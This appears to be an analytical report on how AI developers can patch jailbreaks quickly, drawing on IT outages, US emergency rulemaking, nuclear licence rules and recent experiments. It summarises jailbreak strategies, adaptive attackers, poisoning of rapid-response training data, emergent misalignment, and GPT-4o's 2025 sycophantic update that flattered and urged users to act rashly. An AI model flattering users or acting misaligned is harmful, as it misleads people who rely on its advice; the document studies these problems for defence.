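CrowdStrike corrected the number of fields and now tests every new pattern file before release. It also releases the files in stages, and customers can delay or refuse them. Meyers told the House hearing that CrowdStrike cannot override a customer's choice, even for a serious threat, and that customers who wait go without the latest protection. Giving customers this choice is reasonable when they bear the risk. An AI developer has less reason to offer it, since a customer who wants to keep an old safeguard may be exploiting its weakness, and other people would suffer the harm.

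CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the sensor can now detect repeated crashes and automatically switch the machine into safe mode. This addresses the crash loop that kept machines from recovering after the company withdrew the faulty file. The article gives no figures on how many faulty files the stages have stopped, so it is evidence that the company built the protections, but not of how well they work.

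After its November outage, Cloudflare promised to roll out configuration changes gradually, but it had not finished the work when the December outage happened. It finished in May 2026. Cloudflare reports that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes now roll out gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback. It also created backup access routes for 18 key services and had more than 200 staff practise using them. The company believes this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, because both faults produced errors immediately, and health checks are best at detecting such errors.

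An outage in February 2026, while the work was still under way, gives mixed evidence. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that engineers were replacing a risky manual task with an automated one as part of the same programme. The new task was supposed to remove only the blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle, but a bug made it start removing every block. It had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or 25%, when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes.

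Tuber and Trumic note that most of these customers avoided the outage because the change reached them gradually. But no health check stopped the task, which at the same pace would have removed the remaining blocks in about two and a half hours. After it stopped, engineers needed over four more hours to restore everything. Cloudflare was still building its automatic safeguards and had not yet put them into service for this system, so this case doesn't show whether the finished programme works.

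### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, outages struck Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. It also reports that AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, in October, and that the rush to fix them caused some limited outages and delays. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed this patching for the NSA's outage, saying that some systems did "not come back up". The NSA said only that the network had gone offline during scheduled maintenance.

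Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun deploying in the summer. The case shows that a fault can stay hidden for months, far longer than any staged rollout of an emergency change would last. It is not evidence about hurried patches, because Microsoft has not said what the fix was for.

Brett Goldstein, a former chief information officer of Chicago, used to let other organisations try a patch first in case it broke something. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, argues that companies can no longer wait like this, because attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws within days. This is a good reason not to wait for weeks, but a much weaker reason to skip a staged rollout of a few hours, which would have been long enough to catch the faults that CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sent to everyone at once.

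## Acting first and justifying later in US rulemaking and nuclear plants

A company can relax its own change procedure whenever it likes, but some emergency procedures are set by law. In the United States, a government agency can sometimes put a regulation into force before the public has commented on it, though it may have to defend that decision in court afterwards. The operators of a nuclear plant can also depart from its licence to protect the public, but they have to report the decision to a regulator.

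### The good cause exception

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally makes a rule by publishing a proposal, taking comments from anyone, considering them, and publishing a final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that an agency may skip the proposal and the comments if it finds, for "good cause", that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must publish that finding with the rule and briefly give its reasons.

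Only some of these cases are emergencies. *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates agencies for Congress, found that agencies tend to use "contrary to the public interest" for emergencies and "impracticable" for legal deadlines. They use "unnecessary" for technical corrections, such as updating an office address, and for rules whose content Congress has already dictated. Correcting an address is closer to what ITIL calls a standard change.

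An agency that uses the exception often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately. The agency asks for comments and typically promises to answer the significant ones in a final version, and the interim rule stays in force until then. This works much like an emergency change with a retrospective review, except that the Act doesn't require the agency to do the review.

Courts interpret the exception narrowly and expect an agency to show evidence of the specific harm the normal procedure would cause. One appeals court let the Federal Aviation Administration skip public comment on helicopter safety rules in Hawaii after seven fatal accidents in nine months. Another refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency skip it to spare a company the cost of complying with a rule, because almost every new rule costs somebody money.

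An agency's own delay also weakens its claim of urgency. Courts have rejected such claims from agencies that had waited six to eight months, and in one case two years, although the Supreme Court accepted two months of preparation for a COVID-19 rule. By the same reasoning, a developer that had known about a jailbreak for six months could hardly claim that it had no time to test a fix.

Sometimes announcing a rule in advance would itself cause harm. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, courts let the government impose price controls without warning, because sellers who knew that a freeze was coming could have raised prices first. A developer has a similar reason not to publish a jailbreak before it has a fix. But this only justifies temporarily withholding information from outsiders, not skipping tests that the developer can run in private.

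A court that finds no good cause will usually cancel the rule. The agency can often avoid this by taking comments after publication and then issuing a final version. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that a request for comments on an interim rule could serve the same purpose as one on a proposed rule. Courts may also dismiss a challenge to an interim rule once a final one has replaced it. An agency can therefore keep an interim rule in force for months without any court deciding whether the matter was urgent.

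### How often agencies finished the review

For its 2012 audit, GAO drew a random sample of 1,338 final rules published from 2003 to 2010. It estimated that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules and about 44% of other rules without a proposal. Major rules are broadly those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. Agencies cited good cause for 77% of the major rules that had no proposal.

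GAO then examined 123 major rules issued without a proposal. It included all such rules from 2007 to 2010 but only a sample from the four years before, so the results can't be generalised to all others. Agencies had cited good cause for 92 of the 123 rules, but said they were responding to an emergency in only 19 cases. They more often cited a deadline in a law (36 rules) or a law that set the rule's content (31 rules).

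Agencies asked for comments on 77 of the 123 rules, or 63%. By the end of June 2012, they had published a follow-up rule for 51 of the 77. For the other 26, about a third, they had published neither a follow-up rule nor any response, although the public had commented on at least 15 of them. One of these rules, which defined a "pre-existing condition" under the Affordable Care Act, drew 4,627 comments. Officials told GAO that about 4,100 of them concerned a single point and that the comments had informed later guidance. That may well be true, but commenters had no published response to check it against. The newest rules were only about 18 months old then, so some responses may have come later.

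Agencies changed the text of 31 of the 51 rules they followed up on, mostly in response to comments. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, dropped two requirements from a rule on screening air cargo, which made the rule cheaper to follow. This is good evidence that a review can still improve a decision already in force. But agencies may be more likely to return to rules they already want to amend, so it doesn't follow that 60% of the neglected rules needed changing too.

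GAO recommended that the White House's budget office issue guidance encouraging agencies to respond. The office disagreed at first. It later accepted that agencies should respond, but said it planned no further updates. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers 116 major interim final rules from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them (71%). They asked for comments on all but one, yet they never issued a final version of 64 of the 116 (55%). They documented how they had considered the comments for 49 of the 52 rules they did finalize.

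The two audits aren't directly comparable. GAO describes the change in requests for comments, from 63% to 99%, as an increase, but the second audit left out rules issued as final from the start, and interim rules normally invite comments. Some of the unfinished rules may also have needed no final version, such as the 30 of the 116 that implemented a temporary programme of pandemic loans to small businesses. Even so, in both audits, agencies asked for comments far more reliably than they completed the process.

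### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to repeal unlawful regulations and to attach to each repeal a brief statement of why the good cause exception to notice and comment applied (White House, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*). *Rescission of Regulations Without Notice and Comment* (JD Supra) summarises the administration's argument that comments were unnecessary if a Supreme Court ruling required the repeal anyway, and that keeping an unlawful rule in force was itself against the public interest.

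Critics reply that the agency would be deciding for itself that its rule was unlawful. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, add that an agency with a new reading of the law often still has choices, such as repealing only part of a rule, and that public comments could inform those choices. This seems right except where a court has already struck down the whole rule. Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few agencies had used the argument so far.

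The critics also cite the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that the administration skipped notice and comment for about 31% of its final rules between January and July 2025. That share is not unusually high compared with GAO's figures for 2003 to 2010, if the counts are comparable. The critics have a stronger case about which rules the administration issued without the procedure than about how many.

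In July 2025 the EPA issued an interim rule that moved several deadlines in its pollution standards for steel mills from 2025 and 2026 to April 2027. The EPA cited the difficulty of complying, according to the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in the case. Environmental groups sued, arguing among other things that the agency had no good cause. In December the EPA replaced the interim rule with a final one. In July 2026 the court upheld the new deadlines and held that the final rule had "superseded" the complaint about procedure (Courthouse News' *DC Circuit lets EPA delay stricter emission standards at steel mills*).

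The court accepted the EPA's explanation that the mills could not have met the original deadlines, so the extension may have been reasonable. But the mills benefited from it for five months before the final rule, and the court didn't rule on whether the EPA was entitled to skip public comment. The EPA's position was weaker on coke ovens, which supply the steel industry. It had delayed their deadlines in the same way, but after a lawsuit it affirmed that the plants could comply, according to *EPA Reverses Course on Toxic Emissions from Steel Industry Coke Ovens* by Earthjustice, a legal group that opposed the delay.

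Courts can also act before an agency finishes its review. In September 2025 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration sharply restricted commercial driving licences for people whose permanent home is abroad, citing public safety as its good cause. In *Jorge Lujan v. FMCSA* (D.C. Circuit, 2025), two of three judges suspended the rule while the case continued. The agency had admitted that it lacked sufficient evidence linking a driver's home country to safety. Its data suggested that these drivers held about 5% of commercial licences but were involved in only about 0.2% of fatal crashes.

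The third judge, Karen Henderson, accepted the agency's other argument, that advance notice would have set off a rush of applications. The number of licences issued had nearly doubled in the month before an earlier deadline. She also noted that the agency's figure of "at least" five fatal crashes was not a complete count. A rush was plausible, but it would have been dangerous only if the applicants were dangerous, and the agency had little evidence that they were.

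The Biden administration also lost a case over a rule it issued by a fast route. In *State of Mississippi v. Department of Energy*, federal appeals judge Oldham (2026) describes how the department proposed efficiency standards for stoves through the normal process and met heavy objections. It then issued many of the same standards through a procedure that Congress had created for rules with broad agreement. That procedure comes from an energy law, not the good cause exception, but it was similarly attractive because the normal process had gone badly.

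### Departing from a nuclear plant's licence

A nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, enforced by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that limit how staff may run the plant and state, for example, which safety equipment must be working. Following them exactly could be dangerous in an unforeseen accident, so paragraphs (x) and (y) of the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54 allow staff to depart from them in an emergency without asking the NRC first. The NRC's newer rules for reactors use nearly the same wording.

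The first condition is that the action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety. Avoiding an expensive shutdown doesn't qualify. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes a separate procedure for cases in which obeying the licence would force a shutdown with no safety benefit. In those cases, the NRC itself decides whether to waive enforcement. This option gives plants less reason to present a costly problem as a dangerous one.

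The second condition is that no permitted action offering adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". Suppose a licence limits how fast staff may cool the reactor, and a leak seems to call for faster cooling. If staff can see that starting a backup pump would keep the fuel safe without exceeding the limit, they have to use the pump. If no such option is apparent, they may exceed the limit, even if an engineer thinks of one the next day. Staff therefore have to consider the permitted options, but they don't have to spend an hour searching for one that would work while the leak gets worse.

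The third condition is that a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone acts. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* clarifies that this is the lowest rank that may do so. Senior operators hold personal licences from the NRC, so they have technical training and a licence of their own to lose. They are also at the plant, so they can give approval quickly.

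Finally, the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires the plant to notify the NRC of such a departure as soon as practical, and within an hour at most, and to send a written report within 60 days. Because of these deadlines, the staff will still remember the details when they report, and the plant has little time to agree on a flattering account.

These conditions are harder to stretch than the good cause exception because a plant has to meet all of them, whereas an agency needs only one of its three grounds. An agency can also argue that comments are "unnecessary" without claiming that anyone is in danger, but the nuclear rule has a single purpose and gives a plant no equivalent argument. The NRC learns of every reported departure within an hour, while a court examines an agency's claim only if somebody sues. These differences are a reason to expect little abuse, but they don't show how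 much has occurred.

### What a company can copy

A developer could adopt most of the nuclear conditions for changes to its own model. To show immediate need, it would have to give evidence of the harm a jailbreak was causing or was about to cause. It would then check whether an already approved measure, such as suspending the accounts involved or restoring an earlier, tested classifier, could protect people adequately. If so, an untested patch would not qualify as an emergency change. An emergency patch would need approval from a named engineer with the right expertise, and the developer would tell someone outside the team about it within the hour.

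A nuclear plant, though, can depart from its licence only until the danger has passed. An emergency patch is more like an interim final rule, because it stays in service until someone replaces it. A developer could leave the review unfinished, as agencies have done. According to the Congressional Research Service, a bill introduced in Congress would have made many interim rules expire after 180 days unless the agency had started the normal procedure. An AI developer could set a similar deadline, but letting a safeguard expire might reopen the vulnerability, so the developer would have to restrict access to the model instead.

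The bigger difference is who enforces the rules. People harmed by an agency's rule can sue, and judges can demand evidence and cancel the rule. The NRC can penalise a plant or suspend its licence. A company that follows only its own policy can decide for itself whether an emergency was genuine, and can rewrite the policy if the emergency did not qualify. An agency has to publish its reasons along with the rule, but a company's users may never learn that a patch skipped tests unless the law requires disclosure.

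Even though courts can enforce the procedure, agencies didn't finish a third of the reviews in GAO's first audit. A company under less pressure could easily do worse. But its safety tests don't depend on thousands of public comments, so it can set them to start automatically when the patch goes live.

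## Experiments on fixing jailbreaks quickly

How much a few hours of testing can reveal depends on what the developer changed. Experiments since 2024 suggest that a retrained classifier can stop a known jailbreak within about a day, and that its main side effects are fairly easy to measure. Retraining the model itself is riskier because it can change answers on subjects nobody thought to test.

### Learning from a single jailbreak

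The idea of competing with attackers on speed comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which suggested that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly train against each one, instead of relying on a defence never to fail. The paper noted that attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. According to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic adopted the method for the safeguards it introduced in 2025.

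To test the idea, Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench, a benchmark based on six known jailbreak strategies. Some disguise a harmful request, for example by encoding it or placing it inside another task. Others lead the model towards a forbidden subject over several messages, or fill the prompt with examples of a model complying. Each strategy has an altered version, to simulate an attacker who modifies a known technique after the developer has responded to it. The researchers ran the attacks against GPT-4o and two smaller open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They protected each model with Llama Guard 2, a classifier that checks requests before the model answers them.

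The defender saw as few as one successful attack per strategy. Since one example is too little to train on, another language model wrote up to 1,000 variants per strategy that used the same technique to ask for different harmful things.

The study compared five defences built on these variants. One trained the classifier further, or fine-tuned it, on the variants and an equal number of harmless requests. Another generated rules that blocked prompts containing certain text patterns. A third used a simpler statistical classifier to sort prompts by numerical summaries of their content. The other two defences involved no training. One gave Llama Guard the five most similar known attacks alongside each new request, and the other added a safety reminder to the end of the user's prompt.

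Fine-tuning the classifier worked best. With one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6% (a factor of more than 240) and that of the altered versions by 93.6% (a factor of more than 15). The larger figure is imprecise because it depends on very few successful attacks. The researchers tried each strategy on 100 harmful requests per model, or roughly 1,800 attacks in all, so even if every attack had worked before the fix, a 240-fold reduction would leave only seven or eight successes.

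The text-matching rules also did well against attacks of the same kind but much worse against the altered versions, probably because a rule depends on particular wording. The fine-tuned classifier generalised better and gained the most from the generated variants. The average attack success rate across both test sets fell from 12% without variants to about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per strategy.

A defence can also look better just because it refuses more. A classifier gives each request a score and blocks it if the score passes a threshold, so a stricter threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless requests. To control for this, the researchers reset the threshold after fine-tuning so that the system refused the same share of requests as before. They then measured refusals on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. All five defences refused more harmless requests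 than the original system, but fine-tuning caused the smallest increase.

This test was fairly easy to pass. The researchers set the threshold on the same examples they had used to train the classifier, where a classifier usually does best, and they acknowledge that part of the result may come from fitting it to WildChat. Their WildChat requests had also passed through filters for inappropriate content, so they probably included few borderline questions, such as those a biology student might ask, which a stricter classifier is most likely to block.

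The benchmark has other limits. The researchers fixed the attacks in advance, so no attacker tried to get around the new classifier. The models belong to an older generation. The only side effect the researchers tested for was refusal of harmless requests, so a retrained classifier could have become worse at catching unrelated kinds of harm without affecting the results. They also measured how many examples a defence needed, but not how many hours it took. The method assumes that someone notices the first successful jailbreak and that it does limited damage. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate if a single dangerous answer could cause serious harm.

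### Repeated retraining

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how long Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen, takes to update a small safeguard classifier in a commercial product when customers' traffic reveals a gap. Staff spend about two hours confirming the problem and preparing at least 30 examples. Language models then take five hours to write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples. Checking and selecting them takes three hours, and training takes six. Some rounds need another eight hours of corrective training.

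A round therefore takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff labelled examples by hand. This range must exclude the company's release review, since the other stages already add up to 16 hours. From April to June 2026 the system closed 14 of 15 new gaps. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

Sangfor releases a new version of its classifier only if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops by no more than five points on any earlier one. F1 falls both when the classifier misses harmful requests and when it blocks harmless ones. Because the five-point limit applies only to the change from the previous version, a classifier could lose four points on an old threat in each of five rounds, 20 in total, and stay within the limit each time. This did not happen in the six rounds that Ming and colleagues report,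 where the score on the first threat stayed between 95.2 and 96.7. But a developer that copied the rule should also compare each new version with the original.

The company trains each version of the classifier from the same base model on all the examples collected so far. This takes longer than adjusting the latest version, but it helps the classifier retain what it learned earlier and lets engineers discard a bad round completely.

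Updating a classifier can be faster if developers leave its original weights unchanged and train only a small set of additional ones. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this method on ten types of jailbreak in *AdaptiveGuard*. Their classifier reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two update steps, each using a single example. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts was then 85%, compared with 80% when the researchers retrained all its weights.

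These results may be too favourable, because every example in the updates was a jailbreak and the ordinary test prompts were short messages in plain language. A classifier that had learned to block anything in an unusual format would have passed both tests, even if it also blocked a programmer's harmless code.

AdaptiveGuard also starts an update only when a prompt looks unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it on Sangfor's threats, two kinds of misinformation never triggered an update because they looked like ordinary text, so fast retraining couldn't help.

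### Attackers who try again

None of these tests included an attacker who responded to the fix. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measured how much that matters for fixes that need no training. One fix adds a reminder of the model's safety duties to the prompt. Another marks the user's message as data and tells the model not to obey instructions inside it. The strongest defence combined both with a check in which the model rereads its own answer before releasing it.

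The researchers first ran a fixed set of 300 harmful prompts against each defence. They then had another language model act as the attacker and rewrite its prompt after each failure, with up to ten attempts per request. The table shows the share of the 300 requests for which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen 2.5 7B, fixed prompts | Qwen 2.5 7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed prompts | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
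|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marking the message as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Combined defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Qwen, the combined defence stopped 71% of the successful attacks in the fixed test but only 39% when the attacker had ten attempts. This difference could change the decision whether to patch early. In the invented example from the start, a patch that stops 39% of the misuse prevents about 51 units of harm instead of 130, and the break-even point falls from 16 days to about six.

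The fixed test can also lead developers to choose the wrong fix. On Llama, the reminder and the marking did about equally well on that test, but an attacker with ten attempts beat the marking almost twice as often as the reminder. Most of the attacker's advantage came from trying again. In a smaller test on Qwen, an attacker that couldn't read the model's replies still beat the combined defence on 41 of 100 requests, compared with 48 when it could read them, so vaguer refusals would help little.

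The best evidence on how classifiers withstand persistent attackers comes from people Anthropic recruited to break its own classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares an older design, which checked requests and answers separately, with one that reads each answer together with the request. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the newer one. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, so the difference could be chance.

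The newer design was a planned improvement, not an emergency fix, but the study shows how long it takes to find out whether a classifier is robust. On the older design, testers took an average of 27 hours to find a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions. They found only one on the newer design, and it took 100 hours. Testers found one serious weakness per 113,000 queries on the newer design. If weaknesses turned up evenly, a quick test with 1,000 queries would have had about a 1% chance of finding one, so passing it would be almost no evidence that the classifier could withstand a patient expert.

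Rapid retraining also gives attackers a new target. Huang and colleagues show that tampered jailbreak reports can make the retrained classifier block harmless requests or miss dangerous ones. This is one reason Sangfor still has a person confirm each new threat before retraining starts.

### Effects on harmless requests

A quick fix can also reduce false positives. Before one of Sangfor's updates, the classifier blocked 67% of the harmless role-play messages in the company's test, apparently because it treated role-play itself as suspicious. After the update, it blocked 1.7%. An update about gambling cut false positives from 17.8% to 1.5% and raised the share of harmful requests caught from 43% to 99%.

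Sangfor achieved this by training on harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. For example, the gambling data included requests for material that discourages gambling, so the classifier couldn't succeed by blocking the whole subject. The mix of examples also mattered. When Sangfor trained the new classifier only on examples the old one had found difficult, it blocked 8.8% of harmless requests about gambling.

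Those figures cover only the subject of each update. There were small losses elsewhere, such as a four-point drop on one public moderation benchmark after the gambling update. Later versions recovered most of the lost performance.

The prompt-level fixes did worse. Bayoumi and colleagues tested them on XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts written to resemble dangerous ones. The combined defence raised refusals of these prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The safety reminder alone barely changed Qwen's refusals but nearly tripled Llama's, so a developer has to test even a single added sentence on the model it will use.

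Ordinary users rarely send prompts like those in XSTest, so the rates in normal use would be much lower. To measure them, a developer can run a new classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything. Using this method, Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's improved system flagged 0.05% of traffic, while an earlier version had refused 0.38%. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, those rates would mean blocking 5,000 conversations instead of 38,000. Such a test could take only hours on a busy service. The overall rate can still hide a serious problem for a small group, such as biologists, so the developer also needs to test the classifier on the subjects closest to the jailbreak.

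Training the main model to refuse jailbreaks can have a much larger effect. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on jailbreak attempts. The success rate of attacks on one benchmark fell from 11.5% to 2–3%, but refusals of plain, harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32–36%. On a smaller model, they rose from about 5% to as much as 55%. These figures come from training without harmless examples to balance the attacks.

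*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation. Harmful training prompts also contain harmless words and phrasing, and the model learns to associate these with refusal. If many of the jailbreaks are written as fiction, for example, the model might start refusing to write ordinary stories.

Better training methods may avoid much of this. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), researchers used only 100 harmful prompts to train a model to refuse a disguised request just as it would refuse the plain one. As the title indicates, the model lost little of its general ability, but a model can keep that ability and still become less safe on another subject.

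### Side effects far from the target

Users at least complain about excessive refusals. Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly on subjects with no obvious connection to the training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, which some of the same researchers discovered in 2025. After they trained models to write insecure computer code without warning the user, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

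The cause is still uncertain. One explanation, from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), is that the training strengthens a harmful persona already in the model. When researchers blocked the internal activity associated with this persona during fine-tuning, broad misbehaviour fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added that activity to a model without this training, misbehaviour rose to as much as 45.4%. This is fairly strong evidence for the explanation in the models they studied, because they could both prevent and produce the effect.

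Other researchers found the effect less dependable. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow training did cause misalignment, but small details of the training data strongly affected the result. A few good examples seemed to correct the models almost immediately, but the researchers then noticed that the good and bad answers differed in length. After removing that difference, they could make the models misaligned again. Emergent misalignment may be less common in practice than the first reports implied. But this sensitivity is a problem for a developer in a hurry, who may not be able to tell from reading the training data whether the new weights are safe.

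Further training can also hide the damage. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned version of GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. It then gave almost no bad answers to the standard test questions. But when they asked it to format its answers like computer code, a format that resembled the original training data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned.

Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training produced much higher rates. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time when asked to answer in the code format, but less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions. A developer that finds it has released bad weights should therefore restore an earlier checkpoint if it can, instead of trying to train the problem away.

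A jailbreak fix normally trains a model on good answers, but good training data can also cause misalignment. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 unobjectionable examples of choosing animals by sex, as farmers do when breeding livestock. They then asked the models about equality between men and women. The share of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% before the training to between 29% and 51% afterwards.

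The standard test for emergent misalignment would have missed this almost entirely, since none of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to more than 2% of its questions. In a similar experiment on privacy, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the training data did not reliably help. Adding good examples from the affected subject helped, but a developer can do that only if it knows which subject is affected.

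Bakman and colleagues deliberately wrote test questions that resembled the training examples, which made the effect larger. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. None of these experiments on distant side effects trained a model to resist jailbreaks, so they show that such effects are possible but not how often a real fix would cause them.

Developers also need test results from before the change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that existing safety benchmarks measure how safe a model is at one moment, not how fine-tuning changed it. In the animal-breeding study's separate test of physical safety, the two Llama models gave misaligned answers to 21% and 26% of the questions before any training. Someone who tested them only afterwards could have blamed the training for faults that were already there.

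### Which fixes a developer can test in hours

A retrained classifier is the best kind of fix for an emergency, and Anthropic later chose this kind for Fable 5. Within hours, a developer can check whether the classifier blocks the reported jailbreak and its variants, whether it still blocks older jailbreaks, and how many harmless requests it stops. The classifier may block too much or too little, but it can't give the main model a new tendency to lie or offer dangerous advice. A developer can't learn in hours whether skilled people will find a way around the classifier, so testers should keep attacking it after release.

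Prompt changes are harder to test fully, because a test of jailbreaks alone would not reveal a loss of quality elsewhere, like the one Anthropic's brevity instruction caused in Claude Code. The jailbreak test itself takes little compute, even if the attacker gets ten attempts. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per request on one consumer graphics card, so 300 requests would take 20 hours on one card or an hour on 20.

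New weights can pass the same jailbreak tests just as quickly, but those tests don't show what else has changed. The main obstacle is knowing what to test, rather than computing time. A large developer could probably run a thousand questions about workplace equality in minutes, but few people would think to ask them after training a model on livestock breeding. New weights therefore need a full re-evaluation that compares results from before and after the change, with extra tests on subjects that resemble the training data. During an emergency, a developer should use a classifier or restrict access, then retrain the main model later as a normal change, unless only retraining can stop the harm.

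## Reversing bad updates to ChatGPT and Grok in 2025

In 2025 OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each had to undo changes that made a chatbot behave badly in public. OpenAI's change, in April, had gone through the company's full release process. At xAI, someone edited the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, one night in May without the required review, and in July a software update accidentally brought back instructions the company had retired. None of these was an emergency change, but afterwards the companies rushed to stop the damage with new prompts, a rollback and a shutdown.

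### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. The company began releasing the faulty update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI regarded as a safety concern because many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

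Before the release, OpenAI ran safety tests and automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that OpenAI's published rules for its models include the instruction "don't be sycophantic". But none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack, so a model that encouraged an ordinary user's bad idea could pass them.

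The A/B test was also weak because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and one of the changes in the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well on a test that measures approval, even if it wins that approval by flattery. A developer in a hurry could make a similar mistake by testing a retrained classifier only on examples like those in its training data.

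Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though they didn't identify the fault as sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

Even a vague warning from testers was a good reason to investigate, because this update fixed no urgent problem and users would have lost almost nothing by waiting a few more days for testing. Such warnings don't always justify a delay, since testers' impressions can be wrong too, and a company that waited for every doubt to clear would release very little.

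### A new prompt first, then the old model

OpenAI monitored how people used the update over the weekend. On Sunday 27 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). The company edited the system prompt late that night and began the rollback on Monday. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that on Tuesday 29 April Altman announced that free users had the old version back and that paying subscribers would follow. The rollback for free users was complete about five days after the release began.

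OpenAI did not publish its system prompts, but a user had extracted the text from ChatGPT before and after the edit. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced the edit as the company's first fix, saying that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and that OpenAI had found an "antidote". This diagnosis was wrong, or at best incomplete. As Willison later noted, OpenAI confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback.

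An emergency fix can be useful even if the people who make it misunderstand the cause, but the danger is that they stop investigating once it is in place. If OpenAI had accepted the first diagnosis and cancelled the rollback, the faulty weights would have stayed in service, with a prompt suppressing some of their effects. To avoid this, a developer that patches a model through its prompt should also test the model without the added instruction to see whether the fault remains.

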